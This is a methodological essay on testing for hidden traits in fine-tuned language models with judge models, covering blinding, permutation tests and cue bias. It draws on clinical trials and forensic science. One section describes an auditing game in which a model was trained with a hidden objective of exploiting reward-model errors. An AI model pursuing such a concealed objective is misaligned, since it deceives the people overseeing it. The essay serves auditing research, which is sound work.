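Shuffling descriptions individually can overstate the evidence for a difference between students and controls, because it treats descriptions of the same model as independent. Researchers may be tempted to do it because additional descriptions are easier to get than additional models. In another invented example, there are four owl students and four controls, with 100 descriptions of each model. The describer names owls in 60 descriptions of one student and in 5 descriptions of each of the other seven models, which makes 75 of 400 for the students and 20 of 400 for the controls. If all 800 descriptions were independent, the chance of so large a gap would be below one in 100 million.

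But only one model is unusual, and it had an even chance of being in the trained group. Shuffling the labels of whole models puts it in that group in 35 of the 70 splits. Each of those splits produces the same gap, so p is 0.5. The data are convincing evidence that this student is unusual, but they tell us almost nothing about what owl training does in general.

A permutation test assumes that the items it shuffles are independent. Phipson and Smyth warn that genes often vary together, and recommend shuffling the biological samples instead. Descriptions of the same student also vary together, because they come from the same weights and often from the same 200 answers. Even separate students may not be fully independent if they learned from the same file of numbers, since any chance pattern in that file affects them all. If the claim is about owl-loving teachers in general, each student must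 be trained on its own newly generated file.

In the secret-word experiments, the problem can be more extreme. A model's activations at positions before the user's prompt can't depend on that prompt, so all 20 prompts produce the same activation difference. Four samples per prompt then give 80 verbalisations of a single vector. Hit rates at these positions were mostly all or nothing. In a validation set of seven copies with two training runs, a change in one copy in one run moved the average by about 7 points.

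### Shuffling too late

Shuffling the labels after the judging cannot reveal that the judge saw the true traits. Suppose the describer's prompt named each student's trait, with "owls" above the owl student's answers and "cats" above the cat student's. A describer that ignored the answers and repeated the headings would score 5 on every correct pairing and 1 on every wrong one. The correct total would beat all 23 alternatives, and p would be 0.042, the lowest value possible. Shuffling breaks the match between traits and descriptions whether the describer copied the traits from its prompt or inferred them from the answers.

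The same thing happens if the questions give the traits away, as when an investigator asks the owl student about birds and the cat student about pets, so the first step of the check gives every student the same questions.

The shuffling has to come before the judging to catch such a leak. The researcher can give each of the four students' answers to the describer four times, naming a different one of the four traits each time, which makes 16 prompts. She then scores each description against the trait named in the prompt and the trait the student was given. A describer that repeats its prompt will match the named trait in all 16 prompts, but will match the true trait well only in the four where the two are the same. A describer that bases its descriptions on the answers will name owls for the owl student even when the prompt names dolphins.

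## Blinding the judge, and instructions to ignore what it knows

A judge can't repeat a trait from its prompt if the prompt never names one. Blinding means withholding everything that could tell the judge what to expect: the suspected trait, the hypothesis and the experimental condition. Researchers in other sciences have blinded observers for decades and have measured how results differ when observers aren't blinded.

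In a psychology experiment in the early 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary laboratory rats and told them that the animals came from strains bred to be good or bad at mazes. The students with supposedly bright rats reported better results. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* defines the "Rosenthal effect" as a tendency to interpret a result as the response one expects, even if that response is absent. The "bright" rats may also have run better, because students who expected more of them may have handled them differently. Blinding whoever scores the runs would prevent only the errors of interpretation. An investigator that asks the owl student leading questions may likewise influence its answers, so the investigator needs blinding too.

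### Two sets of assessors in the same trial

The best measurements come from clinical trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same patients, and only one set knew who had received the treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial they calculated

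$$\text{ratio of odds ratios}=\frac{\text{odds ratio from unblinded assessors}}{\text{odds ratio from blinded assessors}}$$

The odds ratio compares the odds of failure with and without the treatment, so a lower value makes the treatment look better. On average, unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 0.64 times those of blinded assessors (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would typically have found about 0.51.

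Yet the two sets of assessors agreed about a median of 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on a median of 3% would have removed the bias. High agreement between an informed judge and a blind one therefore does not prove that blinding is unnecessary. Suppose a blind judge reports owls in 20 of 50 owl students and 10 of 50 controls. An informed judge gives the same verdict on 97 of the 100 models but reports owls in the other three, all owl students. The odds ratio rises from 2.7 to 3.4, an increase of 28%.

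The unblinded assessors were also more lenient than the blinded ones, especially where they expected success. They recorded 18% fewer failures in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups.

For outcomes on a measurement scale, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by 68%, though the interval runs from 14% to 230% (*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*). *The impact of blinding on trial results* gives a within-trial difference of 0.2 standard deviations for such outcomes.

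Comparisons between different trials give less clear results. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found no evidence of an average difference in estimated effects between blinded and unblinded trials. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concludes that a lack of blinding can bias subjective outcomes, but by an unpredictable amount and in an unpredictable direction, so an unblinded result isn't always too favourable. Within-trial comparisons still deserve more weight, because trials that skip blinding may differ from the others in many ways. Researchers using a judge model can always make the equivalent of a within-trial comparison by running the judge on the same answers with and without the cue.

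How much judgment the outcome requires probably matters too, and saying what is odd about a model requires a lot of it. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, found that the average bias from flaws in trial design appeared greatest for subjective outcomes. In the 2012 review, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, although the trend wasn't statistically significant.

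According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analysis can reliably remove the bias from an unblinded trial afterward. A researcher who doesn't know how much a hint changed her describer's output can't subtract that bias either.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

A fingerprint examiner can't stay blind throughout, because she has to see the suspect's print to make a comparison. Sequential unmasking instead controls when she sees it. As Dror (2025) explains in *Biased and Biasing*, she first analyses and documents the print from the crime scene, and only then sees the suspect's. Similarly, he advises police to ask witnesses who know a suspect and watch footage of a crime whether they recognise anyone, not whether they recognise person X. Asking a judge model "Does this model love owls?" also suggests an answer, which "What sets this model apart?" avoids.

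An expanded version of the method covers other information the examiner needs. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* lists three criteria for ordering it, with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. *Decision-making at the crime scene* adds that investigators should record what they learn before and during an examination, but notes that it is unclear how to apply the method at real crime scenes.

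Recording the first judgment doesn't stop the examiner from changing it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners reversed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants deciding how people with a single gunshot wound had died relied more on the context than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first, and changed their autopsy-based conclusions to fit the context. The paper suggests that this happens when the physical evidence contributes little to the decision. A faint preference for owls is evidence of that kind, so the first description has to stay in the results even if the judge later abandons it.

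### A blinding procedure for judge models

Judge models are much easier to blind than people. The researcher controls every word of the prompt, and a new conversation contains nothing from the last one, whereas a fingerprint examiner can't forget a confession. For several owl students and the same number of controls, a procedure might run as follows:

1. A script gives every model a random code name, such as K7, and stores the key in a file that nobody opens yet. Names such as "student_3" or "ft_02" would reveal the condition.
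2. The script puts the same questions to every model with the same settings, and strips file names, dates and system prompts from the records.
3. The describer receives each model's answers in a separate conversation. The prompt is identical for trained and control models, names no trait and allows the answer "none".
4. The matcher receives one description and one trait, which may be the true trait or a decoy. It doesn't see the code name, the condition or the answers.
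5. The researcher freezes the descriptions and scores, for example by publishing a checksum, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone edited it.
6. She opens the key and compares trained models with controls.
7. Throughout, a log records what each judge and each person learned, and when.

The describer and the matcher need separate conversations even if they are the same model. If one conversation does both jobs for K7 and then moves on to K8, the describer has already read "a love of owls" before it describes K8. Freezing the descriptions guards against the researcher's bias rather than the judge's. If she opens the key and finds that a control was described as owl-loving, she may decide the run was a glitch and repeat it. She would be less likely to repeat a run that gave the same result for a student.

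An investigator that questions the models itself also needs the student and the control to be served through identical interfaces, so that it can question K7 and K8 without knowing which one learned from an owl-loving teacher. Surgeons have a similar difficulty, because they usually know what they are implanting. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* reports that in some trials of palate implants, the manufacturer prepared delivery devices with and without the implant, and the surgeon couldn't tell which devices contained it.

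Hróbjartsson and colleagues blinded part of their own review. They scored how subjective each trial's outcome was, and a scorer who knew that a trial showed a large bias might have rated its outcome as more subjective. To prevent this, they masked every table, graph and passage in the trial reports that compared blinded with unblinded assessors. Two authors at a different location scored 16 of the trials. The scorers for the other five came from the group that also extracted the results, so the masking could work only if they scored first. The team reports no accidental unmasking, but a log of who saw what, and when, would let readers check.

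### The blind auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested human investigators in a blind auditing game. They taught a language model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that the training had never rewarded. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

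Four teams searched for worrying behaviour and its causes without knowing the objective or how the model had learned it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke the model into revealing the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it didn't find the objective.

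Nobody had told the successful teams what the objective was, so their answers must have come from the evidence or from good general guesses about how training goes wrong. This is encouraging for the use of blind describers. But only one team had restricted access, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill or luck.

The teams also knew more than the procedure above allows. They were looking for worrying behaviour in a model chosen for an audit, which suggested that there was something to find. All four teams examined the same model and none received an ordinary one, so the game gives no false-alarm rate. Adding two ordinary models under code names would have shown how often a capable team, after days of work, reports a hidden objective that isn't there.

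Marks and colleagues then tried eight auditing techniques on the model without blinding. An unblinded test can show that a technique's output contains traces of the objective, but not that someone who didn't know the objective would notice them. Similarly, the word "options" looks like a sign of financial training only to a judge already primed with finance.

### When the answers reveal the condition

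Withholding the condition doesn't help if the judge can infer it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which this had clearly happened, such as those where radiographs showed the ceramic material used in the experimental treatment, so the assessor knew the patient's group.

The owl student's answers can contain similar traces. A model trained on thousands of number lists may write shorter answers after training, or include a stray list of numbers in a reply about breakfast. The judge could recognise this as a sign of fine-tuning and look harder for something odd. If the control is the original model, without this training, the judge can use these traces to tell the two apart without noticing any mention of owls.

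The best remedy is the control that Egan and colleagues used, a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, which should pick up the same side effects as the student being judged. Editing the answers to remove telltale signs is riskier, because the editor has to decide what counts as a sign and may delete part of the trait.

A researcher can also test the blinding by giving a separate judge pairs of answer sets, one from a student and one from a control, and asking which model went through the training in question. With 20 pairs, a judge that guesses would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A correct answer doesn't always mean the blinding failed, because the judge may have noticed the owls in the student's answers. The test should therefore use answers on subjects where the trait is unlikely to appear, such as arithmetic. If the judge still succeeds, something other than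 owls is revealing which model is which.

Blinding also can't withhold what the judge learned in its own training, such as published work on subliminal learning.

### Faint traits and staged disclosure

A blind describer pays for its independence by missing things. Suppose that there are 20 owl students and 20 controls. The describer, given no hint, names owls for four of the students and none of the controls. Another judge, asked whether each model loves owls, says yes for 14 students and seven controls. (These numbers are invented.)

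The blind describer's reports are convincing, but it missed 16 students. The informed judge found far more of them and wrongly flagged a third of the controls. The blind result is better for making a scientific claim, while someone screening models for a dangerous trait before release might reasonably prefer the informed one, because an extra check usually does less harm than a missed trait.

The usual reply is to do both, in that order. The criteria from forensic science suggest a sequence in which each stage tells the judge a little more:

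| Stage | What the judge receives | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers from one coded model | An open description |
| 2 | Answers from two coded models, one of them a control | How the two differ |
| 3 | Answers from one coded model and a question about one trait, true or decoy | Yes, no or can't tell |
| 4 | Any background that the task really requires, such as the training method | A revised description, beside the first |

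The decoys in the third stage correct for a judge that says yes too easily. Suppose that the researcher asks about owls and, in separate conversations, about five other animals:

| Share of "yes" answers | Owls | Average of five decoys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl students | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Controls | 35% | 30% | 5 points |

The judge answers yes to about 30% of questions whatever the animal. It answers yes to owls 5 points more often even for controls, perhaps because owls are a popular guess. Subtracting those 5 points from the owl students' 40-point excess over the 30% baseline leaves 35 points that neither tendency can explain. With only 20 models in each group, though, the gap between the owl students' 70% and the controls' 35% alone has a margin of error of about 29 points.

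Each stage should start a new conversation. When Tapwal and colleagues corrected the labels within a conversation, their judges changed most of their verdicts. So a describer that had just answered "none" might treat a question about owls as a sign that it was wrong. A new conversation also lets the researcher test the two judgments separately, which nobody can do with a human examiner.

The trait for the third stage must not come from the answers the judge is about to read. If the researcher sees "a taste for night scenes" in an open description of 200 answers and suspects owls, she needs a fresh set of answers to test that idea, because the first 200 suggested it.

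### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

When a researcher can't remove the cue, for instance because the judge's task is to review an earlier report, she might tell the judge to ignore the information it shouldn't use. Such instructions work badly on people. Dror calls the belief that willpower can eliminate bias a fallacy, and says that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. Language models may not share this weakness, and the evidence about them is mixed.

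Kapetanovic and colleagues compared three prompts for GPT-4.1: the plain one, one that required a separate analysis of each criterion before scoring, and one with a warning that earlier scores and revision data "MUST NOT influence your judgment". They tested each prompt with and without the cue. The scores below are for one summary on the 0-to-5 scale, and the accuracy figures are for the 219 marketing messages that the older classifier had got right:

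| Prompt | Score, no cue | Score, earlier score shown | Shift | Accuracy, no cue | Accuracy, wrong label shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 76.3% | 68.5% | −7.8 points |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 68.0% | 62.6% | −5.5 points |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 0.0 points |

In Kapetanovic and colleagues' test, the warning left the shift caused by the cue about the same. It raised the average score with the cue from 3.82 to 4.04, but it also raised the score without the cue. If they had looked only at the scores with the cue, the warning would have seemed to undo about half of the damage. Any test of a remedy therefore also needs a condition with the remedy but no cue.

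The warning cut the rise in the judge's rating for each extra point in the earlier score from 0.27 to about zero, whereas step-by-step analysis nearly doubled it, to 0.51. GPT-4.1 apparently ignored the size of the earlier score, as instructed, but still gave a lower rating when the revision data was present. These results cover only one model and one summary.

On the messages, the warning removed the estimated loss of accuracy, but the 95% interval runs from −5.0 to +4.6 points, so a moderate loss is still possible. With step-by-step analysis, the estimated loss was 2.3 points smaller than with the plain prompt, but the effect is uncertain because the interval for that difference runs from −4.1 to +8.2. Step-by-step analysis also made the judge less accurate on these messages when there was no cue.

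The warning looks less effective on the other 222 messages, which the older classifier had got wrong. When GPT-4.1 was shown the wrong label, the share of these messages to which it gave that label rose by 15.8 percentage points with the plain prompt, 15.3 with step-by-step analysis and 7.7 with the warning. Across both groups, the wrong labels lowered accuracy by 9 points with the plain prompt, 10 with step-by-step analysis and just under 4 with the warning.

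Warning a judge to ignore a cue is worth trying when the cue can't be removed. The warning adds 6% to the number of tokens, compared with 18% for step-by-step analysis. But deleting the heading "fine-tuned model" is much better than telling a describer to disregard it, and Kapetanovic and colleagues also recommend deletion wherever the workflow permits.

### Evidence before the verdict

A more elaborate remedy makes the judge commit to its evidence before it states a preference. In Tapwal and colleagues' version, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support each note. Using only these notes, which it can no longer edit, it then gives scores from 0 to 5, adds them up and gives a verdict.

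They compared this with their plain prompt and with one that listed the same four criteria but didn't lock any evidence. The ranges cover their five judges, and the rise is the change in the share of verdicts for Summary 1 between the blind and true-label conditions:

| Prompt | Ties, no labels | Ties, true labels | Rise in verdicts for Summary 1 | Verdicts revised after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
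| Plain | 0% | 0% | 29 to 49 points | 76–85% |
| Criteria only | 71–84% | 8–22% | 55 to 71 points | 76–82% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 82–94% | 83–93% | −0.3 to 1 point | 5–22% |

Without labels, listing the criteria led the judges to call most of these near-equal pairs ties, which seemed sensible. With labels, most of the ties disappeared and the judges favoured Summary 1 even more than they did with the plain prompt. As in the scoring experiment with GPT-4.1, more reasoning increased the effect of a cue.

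Proof-Before-Preference did far better, but ties were usually the right answer in this test, so a judge that called every pair a tie would have looked perfect. The paper doesn't show whether the method still finds a winner when one summary is clearly better. The low revision rate has the same weakness, because a judge that has called a tie has no preferred summary to switch from when the labels change.

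The verdicts that weren't ties are somewhat reassuring. Pooled over the five judges, there were about 540 without labels and 560 with true ones. Summary 1 won 51% of those without labels and 52% of those with them, so the labels had little effect even when the judges picked a winner.

A describer working this way might answer "none" for every model, including the owl student, so it needs a positive control first, such as a model instructed to love owls.

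The labels also appeared above the summaries while the judge wrote its notes, so locking the notes didn't hide the cue. If a prompt says "We believe that this model loves owls" and then asks for quotations, the describer may well lock in the remark about night hunting and score the model on that. Collecting and locking the quotations before naming the trait would be safer, and is a small case of sequential unmasking. But a blind describer may not quote the remark at all. The researcher can then name the trait and let it search again, if she keeps the later quotations separate.

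### Panels of judges

Asking several judges and combining their answers reduces random error, but it doesn't remove an error that they share. Suppose that the cue moves every judge's score by $b$, and that each judge also has a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the random errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ judges has

$$\text{bias}=b,\qquad \text{variance}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

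The number of judges doesn't appear in the bias. A larger panel only makes the researcher more certain of the wrong score.

A majority vote can enlarge the effect of a cue. If naming owls raises each judge's chance of reporting them from 40% to 60%, and five judges vote independently, the chance of a majority for owls rises from 32% to 68%, so the effect grows from 20 points to about 37. When reports are rare, the vote shrinks the effect. A rise from 5% to 20% for each judge becomes a rise from about 0.1% to 6% for the panel. But judges in a panel seldom err independently, particularly if they are five runs of one model.

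There is little direct evidence on whether panels of judges reduce bias. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test panels. Brown and colleagues took the majority vote of three runs for each verdict, but all three runs had seen the false expert notes, and the judges still followed them. Hróbjartsson and colleagues, who studied human assessors, found one trial whose unblinded assessors reached their verdicts by consensus. Its ratio of odds ratios was 1.06, which suggests no bias, but Hróbjartsson and colleagues caution that chance or some other feature of the trial could explain this.

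Judges from different developers may help with faults specific to one model, such as a habit of answering "owls". They shouldn't read one another's reports before they answer, since Dror warns that linked judgments bias each other. The better use of a panel is to vary what the judges are told. If a random half are told the suspected trait and the rest are not, the blind half gives a verdict free of the cue, and the difference between the two halves' verdicts on the same answers estimates the cue's effect.
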